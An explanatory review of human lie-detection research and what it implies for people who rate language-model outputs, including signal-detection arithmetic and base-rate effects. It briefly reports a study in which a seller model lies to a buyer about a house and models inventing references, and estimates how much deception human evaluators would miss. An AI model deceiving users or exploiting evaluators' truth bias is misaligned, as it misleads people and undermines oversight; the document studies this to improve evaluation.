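# Human ability to detect lies, and what it means for judging AI outputs

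## What lie-detection experiments measure, and what they find

Since at least the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people can tell when someone is lying. In the usual experiment, some participants, the senders, make true and false statements, and others, the judges, decide which are which. Judges who have only the wording of a statement and the sender's manner to go on are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers have tried for decades to raise this figure, with little success.

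Lie detection now also matters to developers of language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. They employ people to rate what a model has written, and use the ratings to train and check the model. In psychologists' terms, the evaluator is the judge and the model is the sender. If the model gave misleading answers, the evaluator would have to notice. How far the older results apply to these evaluators depends on what the experimenters measured, starting with what they counted as a lie.

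### Lies, misleading truths and errors

A lie is a statement that the sender believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. A sender can also mislead with true statements, by selecting facts that invite a wrong conclusion. Both are deception, an attempt to make someone believe what the sender thinks is false. An honest error is a false statement that the sender believes. Philosophers use "bullshit" for a statement, true or false, that the sender makes to create an impression without caring whether it is true.

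Language models offer an example of each. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) had one model play the seller of a house and another the buyer. The seller's instructions listed the house's true features and set the goal of getting the buyer to a showing. In the paper's example, the house is small, but when the buyer asks about its size, the seller lies and says it is quite spacious. If the seller had instead accurately praised the garden and left the buyer to assume the rest, it would have misled with a true statement. A model makes an honest error when it gives everyone who asks the wrong year for a treaty because its training text had the wrong year. A model that answers a request for references with a plausible author, title and journal for an article that does not exist has produced a statement without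 regard to truth.

A lie and an honest error can consist of the same words, but a liar believes the statement is false. Applying this distinction to a language model requires a practical definition of belief. One option is for a researcher to ask the model the same question in a fresh conversation, with no role to play, no goal and no hint of a preferred answer. If the model consistently gives a different answer there, it "believes otherwise" in a limited but testable sense. A single different answer is weak evidence, because a model's output varies from run to run and with the phrasing of the question.

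The other option is to control the model's instructions. The researcher includes the true facts in them, or tells the model to deceive, and compares its statements with those facts. Abdulhai and colleagues used both kinds of instruction. They describe the world as a list of statements, each true or false, and record whether each message from the seller affirms, denies or omits each one. Affirming a false statement or denying a true one counts as a falsehood. Their proposed measure, belief misalignment, is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts after the message, so it can detect when true statements have misled a buyer. On its own, it would detect honest errors just as readily, but in the house sale it points to deception because the seller had the facts in its instructions.

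Some philosophers would accept that overlap, because they hold that a sender can deceive without intending to, or without knowing that the belief in question is false. The psychological experiments use the narrower notion, which is easy to apply because the experimenter decides who lies and therefore has ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each statement was deceptive. Honest errors and indifference to truth rarely come up. An evaluator of AI output gets all four kinds of statement mixed together, usually without ground truth for any of them.

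### The standard experiment

*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) follows the usual pattern closely. 100 students each recorded two 30-second videos at a computer. Before one video, the screen showed a picture and headline from the front page of the *New York Times*, and the student described the story. Before the other, the screen was blank, and nearly all the students made up a news event. Online participants then each watched 20 of the 200 videos, knowing that half of the full set were false, and judged after each one whether the student was lying.

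Most experiments are smaller. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, collected the results of all the English-language studies they could find up to 2005. In the typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, each from a different sender and lasting 52 seconds. Most judges saw and heard the sender on video. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half the statements were lies.

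The judges in these experiments do not know the sender, cannot look anything up, and have to decide on the spot. Bond and DePaulo included only studies of this kind. They excluded experiments in which the judges received training, were told where to direct their attention, had a polygraph record or another systematic aid, or already knew the sender.

### The 2006 meta-analysis

The collection contained 206 documents, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. On average, judges classified 54% of statements correctly. They were right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies. This gap results from truth bias, the tendency to call more statements true than a neutral judge would.

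Average accuracy varies little between groups. More than three quarters of the groups scored above 50%, and fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The best group reached 73% and the worst 31%, but these extremes come from small samples. Studies with thousands of judgments have averages close to the middle, such as 54.3% in one with 10,304 judgments. After removing the variation due to chance, Bond and DePaulo estimate that the standard deviation between studies is 4.5 percentage points. They think the occasional report of 70% accuracy is most probably luck.

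Some conditions shift accuracy by a few percentage points. Judges who see a silent video score 50.5%, close to guessing, against 54.0% for those who also hear the sender. In experiments that compared the two directly, judges who had already seen something of the sender reached 55.9%, against 52.3% for judges who had not. Lies that the sender had no time to prepare were slightly easier to catch. Reading a transcript seems to be about as good as listening. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) gave 246 people statements as sound, video or text and found no significant difference between the formats in how well people told lies from truths.

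No later synthesis has replaced these figures as the standard reference. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) returns to the same meta-analysis and focuses on truth bias and on the even split between lies and truths that nearly every experiment uses.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and criterion

The percentage of correct answers mixes how well a judge can tell lies from truths with how readily the judge says "lie". If half the statements are lies, someone who calls every statement true will score 50% without telling any lies from truths. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology for decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) explain how it applies to lies in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*. Every statement gives the judge a weak or strong impression of dishonesty. Lies give a somewhat stronger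 impression on average, but the ranges for lies and truths overlap. The judge says "lie" whenever the impression exceeds a certain threshold.

The hit rate is the share of lies that judges call lies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truthful statements that they call lies. The 2006 percentages give the following proportions.

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Sender lied | 0.47 (hit rate) | 0.53 |
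| Sender told the truth | 0.39 (false-alarm rate) | 0.61 |

Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that lies and truths leave, measured in standard deviations of those impressions. To calculate it, one converts each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left. The z-score is −0.075 for 0.47 and −0.279 for 0.39.

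d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.075 + 0.279 ≈ 0.20

The criterion, c, locates the judge's threshold relative to the point halfway between the two averages.

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (−0.354) ≈ 0.18

A neutral judge has a criterion of zero, and a judge with a positive criterion needs more evidence than a neutral one before saying "lie". The average judge has a criterion of 0.18 and so leans towards "true". The d′ of 0.20 means that, given a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen truth, the lie would seem more dishonest about 56% of the time.

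Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of the 207 groups with the necessary data and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. These differ from 0.20 partly because of rounding and partly because converting each group's rates to d′ before averaging gives a slightly different result from averaging first.

When discrimination is this weak and half the statements are lies, the lean towards "true" barely lowers judges' overall accuracy. A neutral judge with a d′ of 0.20 would still score 54%. The lean does change which mistakes judges make, as they miss more lies but wrongly accuse fewer truth-tellers. It lowers accuracy more when discrimination is better. With a d′ of 1, a neutral judge would score 69%, while a judge with a criterion of 1 would catch only 31% of the lies, wrongly accuse 7% of the truth-tellers, and score 62%.

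The hit rate alone can therefore mislead. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports a game in which players could suspect one another of lying. They caught 36% of the lies, a smaller share than the judges in the meta-analysis, but their average d′ was 0.77, more than three times the usual value, because they voiced a wrong suspicion on only 15% of the trials. Unlike laboratory judges, they could also treat an unexpected result in the game as some evidence of a lie, and the players whose suspicions followed these results more closely were better at telling lies from truths.

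The choice between d′ and the plain percentage makes little difference when ranking studies by accuracy, since the two correlate at 0.988 across the groups in the 2006 data. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of fourteen experiments with 32,776 judgments from five countries, also finds a nearly perfect correlation. But on bias, it finds that the raw percentages and the signal-detection figures support competing interpretations of the same errors.

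Zloteanu and Vuorre also object to averaging the verdicts. Some senders look dishonest whatever they say, and in a test with few statements, one or two of them can produce an apparent effect that has nothing to do with lying. A short test also leaves some judges with perfect scores, for which d′ has no finite value. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend a statistical model of the individual verdicts that estimates the differences between senders and between judges at the same time.

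### Why the effect size of 0.40 is a different quantity

Bond and DePaulo also give an effect size, d, of about 0.40. For lie-or-truth verdicts, they subtracted the percentage of lies that judges called true from the percentage of truths that judges called true, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of scores across judges. The difference is about 9 percentage points, so d is 0.40 if the standard deviation is about 22 points. This d is a different measure from d′, and it does not mean that judges discriminate twice as well as the calculation above suggests.

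So d compares the average judge's advantage over guessing with how much judges differ from one another, whereas d′ compares it with how much statements differ in the impression they leave. The spread between judges depends heavily on how many statements each one assesses. If all judges are equally able and each assesses eight lies and eight truths, luck alone spreads their percentages by about 17 points, and the 9-point difference gives a d of about 0.5. If each assesses 32 lies and 32 truths, luck spreads the percentages by only 9 points, and d rises to about 1.0. The judges are no better at catching lies in the longer test, and d′ is unchanged.

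The larger number is still useful for comparing lie detection with other findings in social psychology. The ability to tell lies from truths ranks above the 60th percentile of 474 effects. People as a group do have some ability to detect lies. The hit rate and d′ are the relevant figures for estimating how many lies will get past a reader.

### Professionals and confident judges

Most of the people judging statements in this research are students, but Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts and lay people judged the same statements. They counted law enforcement personnel, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors as experts. The difference between the groups was d = −0.025, very slightly in favour of the lay people, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.055. Any professional advantage is therefore probably too small to matter in practice, at least on this task.

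Across all studies, not just those that tested both groups, professionals were 54.5% accurate and lay people 53.3%. Adjusting for other differences between the studies removes about half of that gap. Professionals in this wider comparison were also more suspicious, judging 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for lay people. Experience with liars may make people more willing to call a statement a lie without making them better at telling lies from truths. However, the tests deprive professionals of most of what they use at work, such as a case file and the chance to ask questions.

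Across more than a hundred studies, judges who felt more confident in their verdicts were not significantly more accurate, and neither were older or better educated judges. People also tend to overestimate their skill at detecting lies, according to the literature review in *Lying about money and game points by men and women*. This evidence suggests that an organisation would gain very little by giving extra weight to its most confident evaluators.

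### Objections about stakes and permission

Bond and DePaulo found limited support for the idea that lies are easier to detect when the liar has more at stake. Critics have long complained that laboratory lies are trivial, because a student who invents a news story loses nothing if nobody believes it, while a suspect or a fraudster has a lot to lose and might show it. In 20 studies that varied the senders' motivation, the lies of motivated senders were somewhat easier to tell from truths (d = 0.17). Across the whole literature, accuracy was almost the same for unmotivated senders (53.4%) and motivated ones (53.9%).

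Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest senders looked. Judges called 57% of statements true when senders had no special incentive, and 53% when they had one. Bond and DePaulo propose that people who fear being disbelieved start to look like the stereotype of a nervous liar, even when they are telling the truth. If so, higher stakes would produce more accusations without making them more accurate. Researchers have also studied high-stakes lies, including murderers' lies and lies told under criminal interrogation. Bond and DePaulo put accuracy on high-stakes lies within a few points of 50%, as with other lies.

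Gneezy and Serra-Garcia paid both senders and judges for success. Senders chosen to be paid for their videos earned $10 if they convinced a judge, and judges earned $5 if they were right about one randomly drawn video. The judges believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones, a d′ of only about 0.10. This counters the complaint that nobody in these experiments is trying, but it is weaker evidence about the much higher stakes that worry the critics, such as a prison sentence.

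A related objection is that the experimenter tells senders to lie, so they have no reason to feel guilty. Accuracy is also close to 50% for lies that nobody sanctioned, so the lack of guilt does not seem to explain the low accuracy. But Bond and DePaulo accept part of the criticism. Some people lie much more readily than others, and judges cannot use that difference when the experimenter makes everyone lie.

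Observers also get no information about motive. In another of their experiments, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let senders choose whether to record a true or a false video. When both paid the same and the sender had to convince someone, 94% told the truth. When a convincing lie paid double, 33% lied. When a lie paid double whether or not anyone believed it, 81% lied. An observer who knew only the payments could have made a fair guess about whether most of these senders were lying without watching the videos.

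### The dispute over indirect and unconscious detection

Other researchers accept that people's verdicts are poor but think people know more than their verdicts show. They test this with indirect measures, asking judges for something other than a verdict, such as how confident they feel, and checking whether the answers differ between lies and truths. In a 1997 meta-analysis, DePaulo and colleagues found that judges felt more confident about truthful statements than about lies (d = 0.30). The relation between confidence and accuracy, however, is negligible. A judge can feel a little less sure when listening to a liar and still give the wrong verdict. Some researchers have gone further and argued that people detect lies better through unconscious processing than through deliberate thought.

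Levine (2019) is skeptical that indirect or unconscious lie detection is superior to the direct kind, and his first objection is to how the results are compared. Advocates report direct verdicts as a raw accuracy of 54%, which looks like failure, but report indirect measures by their statistical significance, which looks like success. Direct verdicts are also significantly better than chance, and the indirect advantage disappears when both are converted to the same effect size, d. Direct verdicts have a d of about 0.40, compared with 0.30 for judges' confidence, an indirect measure. Asking judges to rate honesty on a scale does not help either, with a d of 0.34.

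Levine then reviews experiments that compared direct and indirect measures. In two that ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney published in 2014, the indirect measures did better, with d values of 0.32 and 0.27, compared with −0.23 and −0.01 for direct verdicts. Direct verdicts usually score far higher than that, and at their usual level they would have beaten the indirect measures. Attempts to replicate this work have often failed, and Levine counts five supportive results and four contrary ones among the studies he considers.

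The point about mismatched scales is hard to rebut, although d is not a perfect common scale either, because it depends on how much judges vary on each measure. Levine's theoretical argument is more open to dispute because it rests on his own theory of deception, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it, so disbelief takes deliberate effort. He also concedes that a series of experiments by Reinhard and colleagues from 2013 looks like convincing evidence for less conscious detection, and that he cannot rule out conditions in which it works. Even so, little support remains for the claim that intuition is generally the better lie detector.

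Levine is just as wary of the 54% figure when people quote it without its conditions. It applies to judges who decide in real time by watching the sender's behaviour, who see equal numbers of lies and truths, and who cannot use evidence, motive or the content of the sender's claims. An evaluator who reads one answer from a language model on an unfamiliar subject, with no way to check it, is in much the same position, except that they have no face or voice to judge. An evaluator who can run the code or open the cited article has evidence that those judges lacked. Outside the laboratory, people who describe how they discovered a lie mostly recall physical evidence or information from a third party, often weeks or months after the lie, and seldom mention the liar's behaviour at the time.

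## Truth bias and how rare lies are

People in a lie-detection experiment know that some statements may be lies, if only because the experimenter asks them to judge each one. In ordinary conversation nobody asks, and listeners may never consider the possibility. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, has built a theory of lie detection on this difference. He uses it to explain why people miss so many lies, and also argues that believing others is usually the right thing to do.

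### Truth-default theory

Levine (2014) gave the first short account of the theory in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*. Its central claim is that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Someone who hears a colleague describe her weekend passively believes her, without considering whether she is being honest. Levine calls anything that raises that question a trigger. Triggers can include an obvious motive for lying or a researcher's request to rate someone's honesty.

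This default differs from truth bias. Judges in an experiment have already left the default, because the task itself is a trigger, but they still show the bias. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine traces the theory back to an experiment he worked on as a graduate student, in which even judges who had been made highly suspicious leaned towards "true". He first blamed flawed or lazy thinking, but later came to see the lean as useful. He reports never finding the opposite bias in his own data.

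Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, puts people's accuracy on lies close to zero when nothing has prompted them to look for one. If he is right, the 54% from the laboratory overstates how well people catch lies in that situation. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as another participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the assistant. But this example favours his theory, because researchers design the deception to be believable and participants have no obvious reason to doubt it.

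Levine thinks this credulity is sensible, partly because communication would hardly work without it. In *When to believe lies*, he considers it an unthinkable burden to have to assess every piece of incoming information without presuming honesty. He also points out that most of what people say is honest, so someone who believes everything is seldom wrong. But he thinks trust is an advantage only where honesty predominates and being fooled does little harm, while suspicion helps where deception is common or its consequences are serious. The rarity of deception therefore doesn't justify trusting a sender if one missed lie could do great damage.

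### How often people lie

Researchers studied how to detect lies for decades before they looked closely at how often people lie. Most of them cited a 1996 diary study by DePaulo and colleagues, in which 77 students reported about two lies a day and 70 other adults reported about one. For *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) surveyed 1,000 American adults online. They defined a lie as any intentional attempt to mislead someone, including by telling the truth but leaving out essential details. Respondents reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers, and counted lies told face to face separately from those told by other means.

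The average was 1.65 lies, which agrees with the diaries but describes very few of the respondents. Of the respondents, 59.9% reported no lies. Half of all the reported lies came from 5.3% of the respondents, and 22.7% came from 1%. Serota and Levine (2014) also found a distinct group of prolific liars in the United Kingdom. *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* (Levine, 2025) lists a later paper on the same lopsided pattern in seven studies from five continents.

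People may forget their lies or lie about them. Serota and Levine reply that self-reported lying correlates with other measures of lying, as Halevy and colleagues found. A more important limitation is that the American survey counted lies but not honest statements, so it gives no base rate, the share of all statements that are deceptive. It does make a low base rate plausible for everyday life, since most people make far more than two statements a day.

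How often people lie also depends on the situation. Serota and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants tell outright lies in 28% to 75% of job interviews, so an interviewer has much less reason to presume honesty than a friend does. The share of Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's senders who lied rose steeply when lying paid more.

### The adaptive lie detector account

Chris Street, a psychologist, agrees that people lean towards "true" and that the lean is usually sensible, but he does not think it is a default. In *ALIED* (2015), he argues that judges combine information about the statement with general knowledge of the situation and the speaker. Information about the statement includes a confession or the amount of detail in the statement, while general knowledge includes beliefs such as "salespeople often lie to me". The less judges can learn from the statement, the more they rely on general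 knowledge. Because cues to lying are usually weak and most people are usually honest, the best guess in most situations is "true".

Judges who expect lies should then lean the other way. Street cites police officers, who expect suspects to lie and who call too many statements false, a tendency known as lie bias. He also cites experiments in which people reached "lie" verdicts as quickly and easily as "true" ones, which he thinks would be impossible if people began by believing a statement and needed further effort to reject it. Expectations should stop mattering when judges have strong information about the particular statement. In one study Street describes, judges who knew the motive behind each statement were almost always right.

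Street's main complaint about truth-default theory is that it is hard to test. Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so whenever someone disbelieves a statement, a defender of the theory can find something to call the trigger. Street's own account includes the belief that people are fundamentally honest in the general knowledge that judges use, which suggests that more trusting people should judge more statements true. But *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports no such pattern in any of its three preregistered studies. Street could answer that a person's general trust in others is a poor guide to what they expect in a particular task.

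Levine and Street (2024) compare their accounts in *Lie–truth judgments* and conclude that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour but disagree about the process. Street holds that a judge reaches "true" and "lie" in the same way, by weighing each piece of information according to how telling it seems. Levine holds that people believe without making any judgment and need a trigger to disbelieve. The usual experiment is poorly suited to settling this, because asking participants for a verdict supplies the trigger.

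### The Park–Levine formula

Judges are more accurate on truths than on lies. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* calls this the veracity effect and credits the idea to Hee Sun Park. An overall accuracy average hides the difference and applies only when the proportion of lies is the same as in the experiment.

Park and Levine turned the point into a formula. If p is the base rate, then

accuracy = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

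With the hit rate of 0.47 and the false-alarm rate of 0.39 from the meta-analysis, the formula gives these results.

| Base rate (p) | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.61 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 0.61 | 48% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.47 + 0.98 × 0.61 | 61% |

Accuracy falls linearly as lies become more common, by 1.4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of statements that are lies. The judge's ability to tell lies from truths stays the same throughout (d′ = 0.20). So if a team's evaluators score above the 54% reported in the literature on a test set with few lies, that does not show they are better at detecting lies.

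Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the formula in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, 2014). In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest statements, with an average correlation of 0.61. The result was the same whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether or not they already knew the sender.

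### An evaluator with 1,000 outputs

Suppose an evaluator who performs like the average laboratory judge reads 1,000 outputs from a language model, 20 of which are deceptive. The evaluator catches about 9 of the deceptive outputs (0.47 × 20) and misses 11, and wrongly flags about 382 of the 980 honest outputs as deceptive (0.39 × 980).

A flag from this evaluator is weak evidence of deception. Only 2.4% of the roughly 391 outputs it flags are deceptive, compared with 2% of the whole set. Someone who investigated every flagged output would check about 40 for each deception found. Overall accuracy is also a bad measure of an evaluator's usefulness when deception is rare. This evaluator is right 61% of the time, but someone who approved every output without reading it would be right 98% of the time and catch no deception.

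The result is similar for a more trusting group of laboratory judges. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, 394 autistic and non-autistic participants each gave one verdict, and 67% of the verdicts were "true". They caught 35% of the lies and mistook 31% of the truths for lies. An evaluator with those rates would catch 7 of the 20 deceptive outputs and wrongly flag about 302 honest ones.

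The rate of 20 in 1,000 is an assumption, and no single figure could replace it for all uses of a model. A model has many occasions to invent a reference when it must supply references it cannot look up, but almost none to make something up when alphabetizing a list. A developer who measured deception on requests for references would therefore report a much higher rate than one who sampled all user requests. The rate would also depend on whether the developer counted every false statement or only those that contradict the model's answers elsewhere. An evaluator needs to know which tasks and which definition were used to measure a published rate before putting it into the formula.

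### When judges become more or less suspicious

All these calculations assume that the judge's criterion, the threshold for saying "lie", stays where it was in experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths. A judge who knew that only 2% of outputs were deceptive, and who cared only about being right as often as possible, would raise it. Honest outputs would outnumber deceptive ones by 49 to 1, so the judge should say "lie" only when a lie is at least 49 times as likely as a truth to give that impression. With a d′ of 0.20, such an impression would be about 19 standard deviations from the midpoint between lies and truths, which in practice never happens. This judge should therefore believe everything, as Levine's theory says people already do.

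Real judges seem to adjust partly to how many statements are true. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports three studies in which participants judged factual statements, of which either 30% or 70% were true. Participants were more likely to call a statement true when most were true. The increase was between 6 and about 15 percentage points for new, true statements about unfamiliar facts. Participants also accepted more statements that they should have known were false, so they had become more willing to say "true" rather than better informed. Nobody was lying in these studies, and a shift of this size may not carry over to lies. The straight line that Levine and colleagues found suggests that their judges adjusted little, because judges who adapted fully would also have done well when nearly everything was a lie.

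A partial shift toward trust would change the evaluator's mistakes more than its usefulness. If the evaluator became trusting enough to catch only 30% of deceptive outputs, with d′ still at 0.20, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 23%. The evaluator would then catch 6 deceptive outputs instead of 9 and wrongly flag about 230 honest ones instead of 382.

Warnings usually push judges the other way, toward doubt. Warning people that they might hear lies reduced truth bias without removing it in McCornack and Levine's 1990 experiment and in a replication by Kim and Levine. Levine explains that warned judges catch more lies but also doubt more truths, so the gains and losses cancel out when lies and truths are equally common. They would not cancel out for an evaluator who sees 49 honest outputs for every deceptive one. A warning that removed the bias entirely would raise the number of deceptions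 caught from 9 to about 11, and the number of honest outputs wrongly flagged as deceptive from 382 to about 450.

*Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, however, reports that a warning did not change how often judges said "true" overall. Judges believed 73% of truths and 68% of lies without a warning, and 78% of truths and 63% of lies with one, so they seemed to discriminate better without becoming more suspicious. This result conflicts with the earlier experiments, and one study is too little to show that a simple warning makes people better at detecting lies.

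Stel and colleagues reported in 2020 that judges made to feel distrustful rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, with effect sizes of −0.89 and −2.09 in two studies, while trusting judges correctly rated liars as more deceitful. They attributed part of the effect to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this because behaviour such as looking away or blinking is almost unrelated to lying, so relying on it should reduce accuracy to chance, not far below it. He suspects that the people being judged were unusual. In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) stand by the finding and point to earlier evidence that conscious thought can hinder lie detection. Levine has the stronger argument, given how many experiments have found accuracy slightly above chance. Whoever is right about the cause, distrust has not been shown to reliably improve people's ability to tell lies from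 truth.

The criterion also depends on which mistake a judge wants to avoid. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* (Schindler and Reinhard, 2015) gives the example of a police officer, who may think it much worse to believe a liar than to suspect an honest person. A false accusation between friends may end the friendship. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which drawing attention to the consequences of a false accusation led to a truth bias.

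Schindler and Reinhard used a less direct method in their own experiments. They asked some participants to write about their own death and others to write about watching television, on the theory that thoughts of death make people more eager to enforce social norms. Some participants in each group also read a statement about the importance of honesty. Among those who read it, the participants who had thought about death called 51.5% of statements true, and those who had thought about television called 54.9% true. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant on its own. Schindler and Reinhard stress that such shifts have nothing to do with the ability to detect lies. An organisation could probably make its evaluators stricter by telling them that missing a deception is the more serious mistake, but it should also expect more false accusations.

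### Whether people presume that an AI is honest

In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) extends his theory to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI system had made up. Under his theory, the students could have accepted the references without examining them, because nothing had prompted them to ask whether the references were real. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't test the theory, and some of the students may simply not have cared whether the references existed.

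A proper test would give people the same statements from a person and from an AI system, without mentioning honesty, and record how often they acted on a false statement before checking it. Asking participants whether they trust AI would not work, because the question itself would prompt suspicion.

Whether evaluators consider deception may depend heavily on their instructions. If an organisation asks them only which of two answers is more helpful, nothing in the task suggests deception, and truth-default theory predicts that most will not consider it. If the instructions ask whether an answer is misleading, evaluators are closer to the warned judges in the experiments. Street's account puts more weight on experience. It predicts that an evaluator who has often caught a model inventing references will lean towards judging the next one false, but will still trust the model on subjects where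 it has been reliable.

The form of an answer could also affect whether evaluators believe it. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* describes an experiment by Vrij and Baxter in which participants watched videos of people telling 20 truths and 20 lies. Participants tended to believe long, descriptive statements and disbelieve short denials. This result may not apply to text written by a machine. If it does, the detailed explanations that chatbots often give would make evaluators more trusting than the average laboratory judge, causing them to miss more than 11 of the 20 deceptive outputs.

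## Whether accuracy depends on the liar or the judge

An average accuracy of 54% could hide large differences between people. A few judges might be very good while the rest guess, or a few liars might be easy to catch while most are convincing. Whether accuracy depends on the judge matters to an organisation that employs people to check a language model's answers, because it can choose its evaluators.

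Four things can vary when one person judges another. Judges may differ in skill, which d′ measures, and in readiness to believe, which the criterion measures. Senders may differ in transparency, meaning how easily judges can tell their lies from their truths, and in apparent honesty, or demeanour, meaning how often judges believe them whether or not they are lying. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) point out in *Deceptively simple* that d′ and the criterion, calculated from all the verdicts on one sender, also measure that sender's transparency and apparent honesty respectively.

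### How much people differ

In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, this time of individual differences, covering 247 samples with more than 12,000 judges. The main difficulty was separating real differences from luck. Luck's effect on the spread of scores shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of statements. According to *Lie defectives*, Bower's news report on the analysis, Bond and DePaulo used this relationship to estimate how widely people would still differ on an infinitely long test.

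Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) used Bond and DePaulo's equations in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* to predict the spread of scores if 117 judges each assessed 18 statements. The table compares the predicted standard deviations, in percentage points, with the spread that luck alone would produce.

| | Score | Predicted spread | Spread from luck | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
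| Judge's skill | Share of statements the judge gets right | 11.6 | 11.8 | about 0 |
| Judge's readiness to believe | Share of statements the judge calls true | 12.8 | 11.8 | about 5 |
| Sender's transparency | Share of judges who are right about the sender | 9.8 | 4.6 | about 9 |
| Sender's apparent honesty | Share of judges who believe the sender | 13.7 | 4.6 | about 13 |

The last column is the square root of the difference between the two squared spreads. For apparent honesty, that is √(13.7² − 4.6²) ≈ 13. Judges' accuracy varies no more than it would if they all had the same ability. Bower reports that the best individual score in the collection, about 75%, was no higher than the best that guessing would have produced. Senders differ much more than judges do, above all in how honest they seem. Judges believed honest-looking liars more often than they believed dishonest-looking truth-tellers.

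A skilled judge should do well on both lies and truths, but Bond and DePaulo found a correlation of −0.09 between judges' scores on the two. This is weaker evidence against skill than it looks, because a trusting judge gets more truths right and more lies wrong, which lowers the correlation and could hide a small difference in ability. The spread of overall scores is better evidence, because in a test with equal numbers of lies and truths these gains and losses cancel out.

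### The reliability of judges and senders

Law and colleagues wondered whether following a speaker's words stops people from using a talent for reading faces and voices. They played 12 recordings of people speaking German, seven of them lies, to 123 Australian students who did not understand the language well. If some students had such a talent, they should have scored clearly higher than the rest. In a second study, 117 German speakers judged 18 recordings in their own language.

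Neither study found gifted judges. Among the Australian students, judges' ability had a reliability of 0.15, meaning that about 15% of the variation in their accuracy came from consistent differences between them and the rest came from chance. Senders' detectability had a reliability of 0.94, so a new group of students would find nearly the same recordings easy or hard to judge. Among the German speakers, the figures were 0.03 for judges and 0.97 for senders. Only 18% of them were right about the most misleading recording, while 90% were right about the easiest.

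These figures exaggerate the contrast, because an average of many verdicts is more reliable than an average of a few. Each Australian student's score came from 12 verdicts, while each recording's score came from 123. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how a reliability r would change if the number of verdicts were multiplied by k.

new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If each recording had 12 verdicts instead of 123, k would be 12/123 and the reliability would fall from 0.94 to about 0.60, which is still four times the figure for the students. The same adjustment for the German speakers gives about 0.83 for the recordings, compared with 0.03 for the judges.

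### Senders and their individual statements

Most of the senders in these recordings either only lied or only told the truth, so a recording that fooled nearly everyone might reflect the sender's general manner or just one convincing story. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023) separated these two explanations in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* by using several messages from each sender, with more than 45,000 judgments in total.

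Differences between messages explained 21% of the variation in accuracy. Most of this (16.8% of the total variation) came from whether the message was a lie or a truth, and the rest from other features of the message. Senders did not differ in how often judges were right about them. Differences between judges explained less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy, but 12% of the variation in "lie" and "true" verdicts and 46% of the variation in confidence. Some people are consistently more suspicious or more sure of themselves than others, but they are not right more often.

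The result for senders seems to contradict the earlier finding that they differ a great deal, but apparent honesty can explain both. Judges tend to believe an honest-looking sender, so they are usually right when that sender tells the truth and usually wrong when the same sender lies. Over several messages, these right and wrong judgments cancel out. They can't in a typical experiment, where each sender makes only one statement, so the sender looks either easy or hard to read. The common summary that accuracy depends on the liar is therefore too simple, because a sender's manner strongly affects whether people believe a statement but doesn't determine whether it is true.

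### Transparent liars and honest demeanour

Levine proposes that accuracy is consistently just above 50% because a small proportion of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie well. On his account, judges catch the bad liars and do little better than guess about everyone else.

The 2006 averages show how few transparent liars this would take. Judges called 39% of true statements lies, which suggests they say "lie" about that often when nothing gives the sender away. Suppose judges always catch a share t of liars, and call 39% of the other liars' statements lies.

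0.47 = t + (1 − t) × 0.39, so t ≈ 0.13

If about one liar in eight always gave themselves away, that would be enough to raise the hit rate from 39% to the observed 47%. The share would have to be somewhat higher if they did so only most of the time. A very faint signal from every liar would produce the same averages, so we cannot tell from the 54% figure which explanation is right. Volz and colleagues found that senders did not differ in detectability. This counts against Levine's proposal, because judges should have been more accurate across all of a transparent person's messages. It does not rule the proposal out, because a study might include too few transparent people for the difference to show.

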